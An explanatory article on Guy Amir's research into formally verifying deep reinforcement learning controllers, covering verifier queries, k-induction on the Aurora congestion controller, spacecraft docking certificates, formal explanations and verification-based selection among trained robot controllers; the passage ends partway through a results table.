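# Guy Amir on formal verification for the safe deployment of learned controllers

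## Why Amir wants proofs as well as tests

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers first applied it to hardware and hand-written programs. More recently, researchers have extended it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training, and in particular to networks that control something, such as a robot, an aircraft or the flow of data out of a server.

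Guy Amir is a computer scientist who works on networks of this kind. He did his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem from 2021 to 2024 under Guy Katz, with a thesis called *Efficient and Scalable Verification of Safety-Critical Systems*, and then became a postdoctoral researcher with Nate Foster at Cornell University. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-wrote on a wildfire detector, still gave Cornell as his address in June 2026. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper he also co-wrote, lists seven institutions for its authors, and Cornell is not among them, so his present post is unclear. Nearly all his papers have several authors, who make the argument together.

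### The argument

The networks here are controllers (also called policies), which map an observed state of the world to an action. Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains them by trial and error. At each time step $t$, the network receives a state and outputs an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the training algorithm assigns a numerical reward $r_t$. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

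One of Amir's main examples is Aurora, a controller that Jay, Rotman and colleagues introduced in 2019. Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet. Its inputs are statistics about its last few rate changes, such as the fraction of data packets lost and how long the rest took to arrive. Its output raises the rate, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) lists database management, compiler optimization, routing and video streaming among the fields where DRL had surpassed the state of the art. In their conference slides of October 2021, Amir, Schapira and Katz explain that experts used to build these systems by hand, and that the learned replacements outperform the hand-built ones in various settings but are "black boxes". An engineer who wrote a rule for sending data can reread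 it and work out what it does when packets start to go missing, but nobody can do that with a table of weights. To show why running a controller many times does not prove it safe, the slides quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, with the date 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

Dijkstra had ordinary programs in mind, but his remark arguably applies even more strongly to neural networks. The controller of the small robot in one of Amir's later studies has nine numerical inputs. Testing ten values of each input in every combination would take a billion trials and still leave everything between the grid points unexamined. With a handwritten program, a tester can often argue that the values in between behave alike because the same line of code handles them. That argument is weaker for networks, because a slight distortion of the input can produce a severe error.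 Amir, Schapira and Katz attribute this weakness to effectively all modern networks. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) add in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* that a network may fail on inputs it never met in training. Training also does little to prevent rare failures, because its objective is an expected total, which is an average that hardly changes if a failure occurs once in a hundred thousand steps. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that poor reliability limits the use of DRL where safety is critical.

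A verifier is a program that takes a network, a requirement and a specified set of inputs. It tries either to prove that the requirement holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample, an input that violates it. A counterexample is useful because an engineer can use it to reproduce the bug.

Proof should also be compared with better testing than picking inputs at random. In a gradient attack, for instance, a program follows the slope of the network's output towards a violation. This is quick even on large networks. But when Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) ran such attacks alongside a verifier in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, the attacks missed many violations. More fundamentally, an attack that finds no violation does not show that there are none.

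None of this makes trial runs redundant, and Amir doesn't treat them that way. But when he and his co-authors use the word "complementary" in the robot paper, they are referring to other techniques for safe DRL, not trial runs. These techniques include reshaping the reward during training and adding a shield, a separate component that replaces the controller's action at run time when the action would break the specification. Verification can be used with either, because it doesn't change the controller's decisions and helps people choose among finished controllers.

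Amir and his co-authors also use verification to complement testing. They kept only controllers that had succeeded in at least 96% of runs during training, verified those, and then tried out violations on a physical robot. The success rate shows whether a controller is good at the task, which a short list of prohibitions cannot show, and the run on the real robot checks that a violation does not exist only in the mathematical model.

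### Putting the question to a network

The networks in these two studies are simple. Their neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its values from the layer before. In a weighted-sum layer, each neuron multiplies the previous values by fixed weights, adds them up and adds a constant. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer, each neuron applies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$ to a single number, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network is nonlinear only because ReLU changes slope at zero. Where no ReLU input crosses zero, the network is a linear function, which is easy to reason about.

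A verification query consists of the network $N$, a precondition $P$ on the input, and a postcondition $Q$ on the output. The verifier looks for an input $x_0$ that satisfies $P$ and for which $N(x_0)$ satisfies $Q$. The postcondition usually encodes the *negation* of the requirement, so such an input violates the requirement. If one exists, the verifier answers SAT (for "satisfiable") and returns it. If none exists, it answers UNSAT, which means that the requirement holds for every input that satisfies $P$.

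A network with two inputs is enough to show how a verifier gets to its answer. Let

$$N(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),$$

with both inputs between 0 and 1. Imagine that the output is a speed command, and that it must never exceed 1. Then $P$ is the condition that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and $Q$ is $N > 1$.

Bounding each neuron separately takes little computation. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU gives at most 1, and so does the second. Hence $N \le 2$, which is correct but doesn't rule out a speed of 1.5. The bound is loose because it ignores that both neurons depend on $x_2$. The first reaches 1 only when $x_2 = 0$ and the second only when $x_2 = 1$, so they can't both reach 1 on the same input.

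The remedy is to split on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the first ReLU passes its input through, and $N = (x_1 - x_2) + x_2 = x_1$.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, the first ReLU gives 0, and $N = x_2$.

So $N$ is the larger of the two inputs, which is never more than 1, so the query "$N > 1$" is UNSAT. If the requirement were that the speed never exceed 0.9, the query would be "$N > 0.9$" and the answer would be SAT, with the input (1, 0) as a counterexample because its output is 1.

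Random trials would catch the violation of the 0.9 limit almost at once, because about a fifth of all inputs break it. If the limit were 0.999, the inputs that break it would form a thin strip along two edges of the square, covering about 0.2% of its area. A hundred random trials would miss that strip about four times in five, while case splitting would take the same two steps as before.

Verification gets harder with more neurons. Only one neuron in $N$ needed a split, because $x_2$ is never negative and the second ReLU always passes it through. But each neuron whose sign is open doubles the number of cases, so $n$ of them give up to $2^n$. The robot's controller, tiny by current standards, has two hidden layers of 16 neurons, which makes 32 ReLUs and more than four billion combinations. Verifiers rarely go through them all. Good bounds often settle a neuron's sign in advance, as with $x_2$,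 or show that a whole group of cases cannot satisfy $Q$, so the verifier can skip it. But the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. A controller also acts repeatedly, and to reason about $k$ consecutive actions the verifier in effect needs $k$ copies of the network. Amir, Schapira and Katz acknowledged in 2021 that no tool could handle industrial networks with millions of parameters.

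An UNSAT answer is also reliable only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never returns UNSAT when a violating input exists. A sound verifier can still fail to settle a query. Bounding each neuron separately is sound, since 2 is a valid upper bound for $N$, but it could not settle whether $N$ ever exceeds 1. A verifier is complete if it can settle every query given enough time, and here case splitting makes it complete. In practice, a verifier can run out of time and return neither SAT nor UNSAT.

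A SAT result is easier for an outsider to check than an UNSAT one, because anyone can feed the counterexample to the network and look at the output. A bare UNSAT comes with nothing similar to test, and a programming error in the verifier could produce a false one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, cites work from the same year on detecting such unsoundness.

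### Requirements on whole runs

The speed limit constrained a single output. Most requirements for a controller concern a whole run, and these come in two kinds. The 2021 slides define a safety property as "Something bad never happens" and a liveness property as "Something good eventually happens". For Aurora, one safety property is that when network conditions are excellent (no lost packets, delays close to the minimum), the controller does not lower its sending rate at the next step. The matching liveness property is that if excellent conditions persist, it eventually raises the rate. A controller needs both, because one that never changed its rate would satisfy the safety property but waste most of the connection.

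In the formal version, people mark certain states as bad or good. A safety property fails if the system can reach a bad state, so a finite run is enough to refute it. A liveness property fails only if there is an infinite run with finitely many good states. A trial run can therefore expose a collision, but by itself it can hardly show that Aurora will never raise its rate, since the increase might come one step after the engineer stops watching. A finite run can be enough if the system is deterministic and returns to exactly the same state, because it must then repeat itself forever. Amir, Corsi and colleagues used this to look for robots that endlessly turn left and right on the spot.

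### What UNSAT does not establish

Suppose a faulty sensor feeds the toy network the input (1.5, 0). The output is 1.5, well over the speed limit. The proof that $N \le 1$ is still correct, but it doesn't cover this input, which lies outside $P$. Amir, Schapira and Katz describe the precondition as expressing states that the network might encounter. Deciding which states those are takes a judgement about the world, which the verifier cannot check. Making $P$ as wide as possible doesn't solve the problem in general, because the verifier may then return counterexamples that could never occur. The robot study avoided this difficulty because a robot without a map can meet obstacles in any arrangement, so for a single step the researchers could treat any combination of sensor readings as possible.

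People also choose the requirement, and they may choose the wrong one. A network that always outputs 0 obeys every speed limit, and a robot can meet a requirement to avoid collisions by never moving. Even people who know what they want may be unable to write it down. Amir, Corsi and colleagues wanted to check that their robot keeps making progress until it reaches its target. They found this hard to formulate without a map of the arena, so they settled for checking that it does not turn on the spot forever. A controller could meet this weaker requirement and still drive the robot in a large circle indefinitely.

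How closely a specification can match what people want depends a good deal on what the inputs mean. Amir, Schapira and Katz give this as one of two reasons for starting with computer networks; the other is that the controllers there are moderate in size. Engineers chose each of Aurora's inputs by hand, so "no packets lost" translates directly into a constraint on particular numbers. Requirements can't be translated so directly into constraints on raw pixels. Refaeli and colleagues verified that the wildfire detector's confidence rises as the target gets more intense, and that physically plausible blur changes its response only within bounds. These properties are useful to know about a detector on an aircraft, but they don't establish the most obvious requirement, that it notices fires.

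## Proving and explaining behaviour over many steps

A controller's actions affect what it observes next, whereas an image classifier's answer for one picture has no effect on the next picture. If Aurora raises its sending rate too far, packets are lost, and the loss shows up in the statistics from which Aurora computes its next rate. A proof about a single decision can't show whether the rate then recovers.

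The verifier covers $k$ decisions by linking $k$ copies of the network with constraints on how each action affects the next input. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) gives the worst-case complexity for a network of $n$ neurons as $2^{kn}$, compared with $2^n$ for one decision. Its tool, whiRL, could find violations, but it could prove properties of long runs only under very strong assumptions, such as that every run ends within a few steps. Amir did not co-write that paper, but he and his colleagues presented the tool's successor, whiRL 2.0, in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The new version can prove properties of runs that never end.

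### Bounded model checking and k-induction

Both versions of the tool describe the controller and its surroundings together as a transition system, which has three parts:

- $S$ is the set of states. A state is a snapshot of what the controller can observe, so it corresponds to one possible input to the network.
- $I$ is the set of initial states, in which a run may begin.
- $T$ is the transition relation. It contains the pair $(x, x')$ if, after the network's action in state $x$, the environment can respond in a way that leads to $x'$.

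The network always gives the same output for the same input, but the environment may respond in many ways, so a state can have many successors, even infinitely many. For Aurora, the researchers treated every state as a possible initial state, because a congestion controller should settle on a good rate from any starting point.

In bounded model checking, the verifier looks for a violation within $k$ steps of an initial state. If the result is SAT, the verifier also returns a run that violates the requirement. UNSAT means only that no violation exists within those $k$ steps, so the controller might still fail on the next one.

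With k-induction, the verifier also checks short sequences of states, but they can start anywhere. Suppose a system can enter a bad state $X$ only from a state $Y$, and nothing leads into $Y$. Then a sequence of two states can end in $X$, but a sequence of three can't. Any run that reaches $X$ must therefore have started in $X$ or $Y$, and bounded model checking can confirm that neither is an initial state. Together, the two checks cover runs of every length using sequences of at most three states.

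For a liveness property, let $P_G(x)$ mean that $x$ is a good state. The query is then

$$\exists x_1, \dots, x_k.\ \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i, x_{i+1}) \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \neg P_G(x_i).$$

The verifier checks whether $k$ linked states can all fail to be good. If the result is UNSAT, every stretch of $k$ consecutive states contains a good one, so good states keep recurring for as long as the run lasts. This is stronger than the liveness property because it also limits how long the system can go without reaching a good state.

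A SAT answer to this query is generally inconclusive, since the sequence may begin in a state that no real run reaches. whiRL 2.0 therefore alternates between the two methods. It stops if bounded model checking finds a violation or if k-induction returns UNSAT, and otherwise it raises $k$ by one and tries again until it runs out of time. This procedure is not guaranteed to produce an answer, because if some unreachable states form a loop with no good state in it, the k-induction query is SAT for every $k$.

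### Aurora

Aurora's network has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons and a single output, which is positive when the sending rate should go up and negative when it should go down. The inputs are three statistics for each of the last ten rate changes:

- The latency gradient measures how fast delays are growing.
- The latency ratio is the recent average delay divided by the lowest one so far.
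- The sending ratio is the rate at which packets leave the sender divided by the rate at which they arrive.

After each decision, three new numbers enter this history and the three oldest drop out, so two consecutive states share 27 numbers. whiRL 2.0 adds this "sliding window" to the query as a constraint. Five copies of the network have 150 inputs in total, but the constraint leaves only 42 that can vary independently. It also excludes sequences in which the recorded past changes from one step to the next.

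The first liveness property concerns excellent conditions, which the researchers defined as a latency gradient within a small $\epsilon$ of zero, a latency ratio of at most $1 + \epsilon$ and a sending ratio of exactly 1, throughout the ten-step history. With $k = 2$, the tool proved in a few seconds that Aurora eventually raises its rate if such conditions persist, and that at least one of any two consecutive decisions is an increase. Earlier work had shown that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate under excellent conditions. This is compatible with the proof, which allows a decrease as long as the next decision is an increase.

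The second property is that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor. The proof needed $k = 5$ and took about 4.5 hours. Conditions count as poor here only when the sending ratio is at least 2, so packets leave at least twice as fast as they arrive, and latency stays within the same limits as before. This describes a network with small buffers, which drops packets instead of delaying them, so the proof doesn't cover congestion that shows up mainly as delay.

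Even the first result doesn't show that the rate climbs overall, because a controller that alternated large cuts with tiny increases would also satisfy it. An engineer would also want to know how large a cut can be, and whiRL 2.0 has a second technique that helps with this.

### Searching for invariants

An invariant, in the strict sense, divides the states into two sets with no transition from the first to the second. If all initial states are in the first set and all bad states are in the second, no run can reach a bad state, and proving this requires no unrolling. Finding a useful invariant is undecidable in general, meaning no program can do it in every case. whiRL 2.0 uses a heuristic in which the user picks a template and the tool searches for a threshold.

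To bound Aurora's unwarranted cuts, the tool restricts the inputs to the range for excellent conditions and checks whether the output can be as low as some negative number $b$. It tries a lower $b$ if the answer is SAT and a higher one if it is UNSAT, halving the search interval each time. Eleven queries shrink an interval of length 16 to less than 0.01. The search took a few seconds and returned a cut that Aurora can never reach or exceed under these conditions. The result bounds single decisions, so it is an invariant only in a loose sense, but it supplies some of what the liveness proof leaves out.

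The researchers used a similar search to look for the sending ratio above which Aurora always lowers its rate. They ran it on several copies of Aurora and found that the copies followed different rules, even though all had reached about the same reward in training. Some failed to slow down only when the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest, while for others the absolute values of the ratios mattered.

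### Pensieve and DeepRM

The researchers proved with $k = 1$ that Pensieve, a controller that chooses the resolution of streamed video, lowers the resolution before the download finishes if conditions are poor. They assumed that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

DeepRM, the third system, schedules jobs on a computing cluster. At each step it assigns a probability to starting each of the five jobs in its queue and to waiting. Eliyahu and colleagues had checked three requirements on it. DeepRM met the first, which was not to favour waiting when the whole cluster is free and the queue holds small jobs. It violated the other two, which were to favour waiting when none of the cluster is free, whether the queue holds small jobs or large ones. These results left open the possibility that DeepRM had learned roughly the right policy and failed only on some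 unusual inputs.

whiRL 2.0 ruled that out with a method called abstraction. The user marks some inputs as irrelevant, and the verifier lets them take any value. If the answer is still UNSAT, the property holds whatever those inputs are, whereas a SAT answer may be spurious and send the tool back to the original query. The researchers let the readings of free CPU and memory vary freely and proved, within seconds, that whenever the queue holds identical jobs, DeepRM gives starting job 2 a higher probability than waiting. So the earlier counterexamples were the general case and not outliers. DeepRM also met the first requirement for a bad reason, since its bias towards job 2 has nothing to do with whether the cluster is free. A list of properties that hold or fail would not have revealed this.

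### Docking a spacecraft

In 2024 Amir worked with Udayan Mandal, Clark Barrett and others on a simulated docking task from aerospace research. A small spacecraft has to reach a target spacecraft at the origin of a plane. The controller observes the small spacecraft's position and velocity and sets its thrust in two directions. The spacecraft should eventually enter a square 0.7 metres wide around the target (liveness) and never exceed a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer (safety).

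Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, first tried k-induction on an existing controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow, and in many regions they found counterexamples for every $k$ they tried. In one counterexample, the craft started about 70 centimetres from its target and moved steadily away for many steps before turning round. So they changed the controller to make it easier to verify, an approach called design for verification. They cut the hidden layers to 20 neurons, switched to ReLU activations, removed the current speed and the speed limit from the inputs, and rewrote the reward to favour direct approaches.

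For the new controller, the researchers proved that after some number of steps $k$, either the craft's distance from the target or its speed has fallen by more than a fixed amount. They measured both by adding up absolute values along the two axes, which keeps the query linear. The craft must therefore eventually get closer to the target, because otherwise its speed would have to keep falling until it was below zero. The researchers split the positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis into 71 regions, and the verifier returned UNSAT for all of them, with $k$ between 1 and 12.

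This does not prove that the craft docks, because it might start to approach and then drift off. Mandal and colleagues left the property that would rule this out to future work. The argument about whole runs also depends on the craft staying inside the region they checked.

Unrolling a complete docking manoeuvre was not an option, since in simulation even the quicker controllers took about 50 steps on average. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, avoided it by training a second network next to the controller. This network computes a certificate, a function $V$ that assigns a number to every state. For some constants $\alpha > \beta$ and $\epsilon > 0$, it must satisfy three conditions:

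1. $V(x) \le \beta$ for every initial state $x$.
2. If $x$ is not a goal state and $V(x) \le \beta$, then $V(x) - V(x') \ge \epsilon$, where $x'$ is the state after the controller's next action.
3. $V(x) \ge \alpha$ for every unsafe state $x$.

$V$ then starts each run at or below $\beta$ and falls with every step until the craft reaches the goal. This means $V$ can't climb to $\alpha$, so the craft never enters an unsafe state. $V$ also can't fall forever, because it has a lower bound, so the craft must reach the goal after finitely many steps. This method is attractive because the verifier only has to check a single step, however long the run is.

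Finding such a $V$ is the hard part. The researchers trained the controller and the certificate together, then used a verifier to search for states that break a condition. They retrained with extra points near each counterexample and repeated this until the verifier found none. In 25 attempts, the plain version of the method produced one verified certificate, for the smallest starting area. Fixing the values of $V$ in the goal and unsafe regions by hand, so that the network had less to learn, extended the method to starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis. For larger starting areas, every attempt hit the 12-hour limit.

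They covered more starting positions by chaining certificates. The first controller brings the craft to the target from nearby, the second brings it from further out into the area that the first certificate covers, and so on. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis and took a little over 5.7 hours. This area is smaller than in the k-induction study, but the proof covers the whole task, both docking and the speed limit. The proof applies to the standard linearized equations of motion, so its value for a real spacecraft depends on how well those equations describe the spacecraft's motion.

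### Which inputs forced the decision

Verifiers can also help explain why a controller acted as it did on a particular occasion, which a proof of good behaviour does not do. Here, an explanation means identifying which inputs were enough to determine the decision.

Suppose a controller has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and brakes if $\max(x_1, x_2) \ge 0.5$. At $(1, 0)$ it brakes, and the first input suffices to explain this, because when $x_1 = 1$ it brakes whatever $x_2$ is. At $(0, 0)$ it does not brake, and the explanation needs both inputs, because either could trigger the brake if it were free to change.

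An explanation is a set of input features whose actual values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is *minimal* if no feature can be dropped from it, and *minimum* if no other explanation has fewer features. A minimal explanation need not be minimum. If the rule were "brake if $x_3 \ge 0.5$, or if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both at least 0.5", then at $(1, 1, 1)$ the set $\{x_1, x_2\}$ would be minimal, but $\{x_3\}$ would be the minimum.

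Checking a candidate explanation takes one verification query. The precondition fixes the chosen features, the postcondition is that the decision changes, and UNSAT means the chosen features are an explanation. To find a minimal explanation, a program starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time, keeping each feature whose removal makes the query SAT. A minimum explanation is much harder to find, because the program may have to compare a huge number of sets.

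*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extended formal explanations from single decisions to runs of many steps. An explanation of a run is a set of features from each state that together force the whole sequence of actions. Explaining each step separately is quick, but it produces needlessly large explanations because it ignores how the steps are connected. For example, in a grid world with a fixed target, fixing the target's coordinates in the first state fixes them in all later ones. Unrolling the network takes these connections into account, but the larger network is harder to verify.

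To find minimal explanations, they go through the run in order. While the program drops features from step $i$, it keeps all features of the later steps fixed. The features it has already chosen determine the earlier actions, so the action at step $i$ is the first that could change. The query therefore needs the transition constraints up to that step but only one copy of the network.

The program finds minimum explanations using contrastive examples, which are sets of features that can change some action when altered. Every explanation must include at least one feature from each of these sets, and the smallest collection that does so is a minimum explanation. The program finds the sets for single steps, then works backwards through the transition constraints to check whether the earlier states allow the change.

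Bassan and colleagues tested the methods on 931 grid-world runs of up to 14 steps and 647 runs of up to 8 steps with TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The times in the table are averages over the runs that each method finished.

| Method | Grid world: solved | Time | TurtleBot: solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, network unrolled | 98% | 304 s | 91.2% | 1,084 s |
| Minimal, step by step | 99.7% | 1 s | 97.1% | 764 s |
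| Minimum, network unrolled | 29.8% | 405 s | 27.1% | 2,228 s |
| Minimum, contrastive examples | 99.7% | 39 s | 96.8% | 267 s |

The connections between steps also made the explanations shorter. Explaining each TurtleBot step separately gave 24 features on average, while the step-by-step method gave 6. In one eight-step run through the grid, 5 of the 64 readings were enough to force every move, four from the first step and one from the sixth.

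The TurtleBot runs were a convenient case, though, because in every step except perhaps the last, the robot turned on the spot by 30 degrees, which only shifts its distance readings along by one place. Driving forward changes the readings less predictably, so the constraints would probably be looser and the explanations longer.

The researchers also compared their results with LIME and SHAP, two popular programs that estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. They used each program to select as many features as the minimum explanation had, then checked whether those features forced the actions. For single decisions, LIME succeeded in 15% of cases in the grid world and 20% on TurtleBot, and SHAP in 2% and 23%. For runs of two or more steps, neither exceeded 2.1%. This is a demanding test, since a program passes only if it finds one of the smallest possible explanations, and LIME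 and SHAP rank features by importance without guaranteeing that the top few suffice. But the results are good evidence against reading their output as if it had that guarantee.

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved that for ReLU networks, checking whether a set of features explains a decision is coNP-complete. They also proved that finding a smallest such set is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that most computer scientists believe is strictly harder. Finding the smallest set of features that suffices for every input at once is only coNP-complete, because there is just one minimal set of that kind, whereas a single decision can have exponentially many minimal sets.

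These results concern the worst case, and researchers have since found ways to speed up the search in practice. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025), which Amir did not co-write, describes a method that merges neurons that behave alike to form a much smaller network, whose outputs are ranges that contain the original outputs. Any explanation that holds for the small network also holds for the original, though it may include features that the original doesn't need. The method then enlarges the network in stages and drops features from the explanation, and a user can stop it early and still have a valid explanation. In the paper's experiments, the method was substantially faster than earlier verification-based methods and produced much smaller explanations.

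## Choosing among controllers that all pass their tests

Running the same training program twice gives two different networks, because the weights start at random values and the controller's early actions affect which situations it later learns from. Engineers can run the program many times and keep the network with the highest reward, but often dozens of networks score about equally well. Amir and his co-authors choose among them by using a verifier to check every candidate against the same requirements, then discarding those for which it finds a violation. Engineers don't have to repair a faulty network, because they can take another one from the pool.

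### 780 controllers for one robot

Amir and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot that has to reach a target without a map. Seven laser sensors, spaced 30 degrees apart, measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, up to one metre away. The controller's other two inputs are the target's direction and distance. At each step the robot either drives 5 centimetres forward or turns 30 degrees left or right on the spot.

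The researchers used three standard training algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to, and Reinforce adjusts the choice of actions directly. PPO combines the two ideas and limits how far the controller can change in one update. Each algorithm produced 260 controllers, from 52 random starting points and five lengths of training. All 780 had a success rate of at least 96% in training.

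The researchers ran six queries on each controller, 4,680 in total. Three were about collisions. In each of these, an obstacle is less than 18.5 centimetres away, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side, and the robot has room to turn. The controller violates the requirement if it drives forward anyway. The other three were about loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever, either alternating between right and left or making full circles of twelve turns. The table gives the number of controllers, out of 260 per algorithm, for which the verifier found a violation.

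| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead and to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead and to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| At least one of these collisions | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Alternating turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circles to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Full circles to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

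Of the 780 controllers, 752 could drive into an obstacle that they had room to avoid. The other 28 passed all three collision checks, but 26 of those failed the loop checks. The remaining two were both trained with PPO.

The verifier had 12 hours for each query. It usually took seconds on queries about collisions, minutes on alternating turns, and hours on full circles, which require twelve linked copies of the network. It timed out on 9.6% of all queries, and only on ones about full circles. Those timeouts made up nearly 30% of the full-circle queries, so the last two rows of the table are minimum counts.

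An UNSAT answer also doesn't rule out every collision. The three algorithms produce outputs on different scales, so to compare them fairly, the researchers counted a collision only if the output for driving forward exceeded the others by a set margin. They chose a margin larger than the gap between the top two outputs in 75% of a sample of ordinary decisions. A controller that passed could therefore still hit an obstacle when its output for driving forward was the highest by less than that margin.

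PPO had the fewest collisions, but its controllers were more likely than Reinforce's to get stuck in alternating turns. Amir and colleagues conclude only that PPO controllers cope better with corner cases, not that they perform better. The queries also showed that further training can undo good behaviour. In 21 cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO, a controller could not get stuck in full circles but a longer-trained one from the same starting point could.

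A controller can also pass its tests by being too cautious. The researchers therefore measured "bravery", the inverse of the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which the controller will still drive forward. They found this distance to the nearest centimetre by binary search. One of the two remaining controllers would drive forward with an obstacle a little over 0.42 metres away, while the other never did so at less than 0.88 metres. The braver one is preferable here because it can take shorter paths and reach targets close to an obstacle.

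Finally, the researchers ran faulty controllers on a physical TurtleBot, which collided and went into endless loops as the verifier had predicted.

### Possible failures and frequent failures

A controller can succeed in 96% of its runs even when verification proves that some input makes it collide, because the robot may hardly ever meet that input. Controllers trained with Reinforce and PPO assign probabilities to actions, and the researchers replaced these probabilities with fixed choices before verifying. If the robot instead chose actions according to the probabilities, a violation would show that the collision can happen, but not how likely it is.

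Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a SAT answer alone does not show whether a controller violates the requirement almost always or only in extremely rare cases. They propose also measuring the adversarial rate, the percentage of allowed inputs that violate the requirement. To estimate it, their program computes bounds on the network's outputs over a whole block of inputs. If the bounds don't establish whether the block is safe, the program splits it into smaller blocks and repeats the process. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) defines the same percentage as the "violation rate". Computing it exactly is at least as hard as an ordinary verification query, because the exact rate also shows whether there are any violations.

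Corsi and colleagues found in experiments that violations can cluster in small regions of the input space, where ordinary testing is unlikely to find them. The adversarial rate gives every allowed input the same weight, but a real robot meets some combinations of readings far more often than others, so the rate is not the probability of a failure in use.

### Would a gradient attack do as well?

Verification is slow, so the researchers tested whether a gradient attack could do the filtering. They ran one on all 780 controllers, with the same collision requirements and margin. It found 1,421 violations, while the verifier found 2,126.

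The attack also missed more violations for DDQN than for Reinforce. The verifier found almost the same number for each, 765 for DDQN and 761 for Reinforce, while the attack found 405 and 671. An engineer who relied on the attack would have kept faulty controllers and wrongly concluded that DDQN was much safer.

The attack could probably have done better, since each search ran for 40 steps from a single starting point in the middle of the allowed range. Adding starting points would take little extra computation, but Amir and colleagues found gradient attacks unsuitable for the loops, which involve several steps.

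Counterexamples can also serve as training data. In *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025) also trained image classifiers on slightly altered images that the classifiers had got wrong. On average, images found by a verifier helped slightly more than those found by a gradient attack.

### Choosing without a specification

The researchers could define a bad action for the robot, but this is harder when a controller has to work in conditions that were absent from its training. For example, an engineer may know that Aurora will face much heavier congestion than in training, but not know the right sending rate for each case. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023), Amir, Maayan and colleagues proposed a way to choose controllers for such conditions, and they extended it in a 2024 paper.

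The method relies on a hypothesis adapted from the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*: "successful decision rules are all alike", while each unsuccessful one fails in its own way. If that is true, networks from separate training runs should agree on an unfamiliar input mainly when they are right. An engineer could then find the good networks by looking for agreement, without knowing the correct outputs.

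The engineer first specifies the set $\Psi$ of inputs that the controller may meet. For two networks with a single output each, the pairwise disagreement threshold is the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in that set:

$$\mathrm{PDT}(N_i, N_j) = \max_{x \in \Psi} |N_i(x) - N_j(x)|$$

To compute it, the researchers join the two networks so that they share the same input, and ask the verifier whether the outputs can differ by at least some number $\alpha$. They then narrow down $\alpha$ by binary search, as whiRL 2.0 did for the size of Aurora's rate cuts. A network's disagreement score is the average of its thresholds with the other networks in a pool of $k$:

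$$\mathrm{DS}(N_i) = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{PDT}(N_i, N_j)$$

The method removes the 25% of networks with the highest scores, recomputes the scores among the rest, and repeats this until the remaining scores are nearly equal or it reaches a set number of rounds. It computes the thresholds for all pairs, which is the slow part, only once, because removing networks changes only the averages.

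The researchers tested this on four tasks:

- In Cartpole, a cart has to balance a pole without leaving its platform. The controllers trained on a platform that reached 2.4 units either side of the centre, and the new conditions included positions up to 10 units away.
- In Mountain Car, a car has to build up enough speed to get out of a valley. In the new conditions it started further to the right, already moving backwards, and the goal was higher up.
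- Aurora trained with initial sending rates of 0.3 to 1.5 times the capacity of the link. In the new conditions the rate started at up to 8 times the capacity, and the network could store few waiting packets. The researchers tested one pool of controllers trained in short episodes of 50 steps and another trained in episodes of 400.
- The arithmetic networks learned to add the first two of ten numbers and ignore the rest. They trained on numbers between −10 and 10, and the new range was −1,000 to 1,000.

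Every network in the pools did well under its training conditions. The researchers ran them all under the new conditions to see which ones coped, and compared the results with the method's choices.

| Pool | Networks | Failed in new conditions | Kept by the method | Failing networks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 16 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 16 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Aurora, short episodes | 16 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
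| Aurora, long episodes | 16 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
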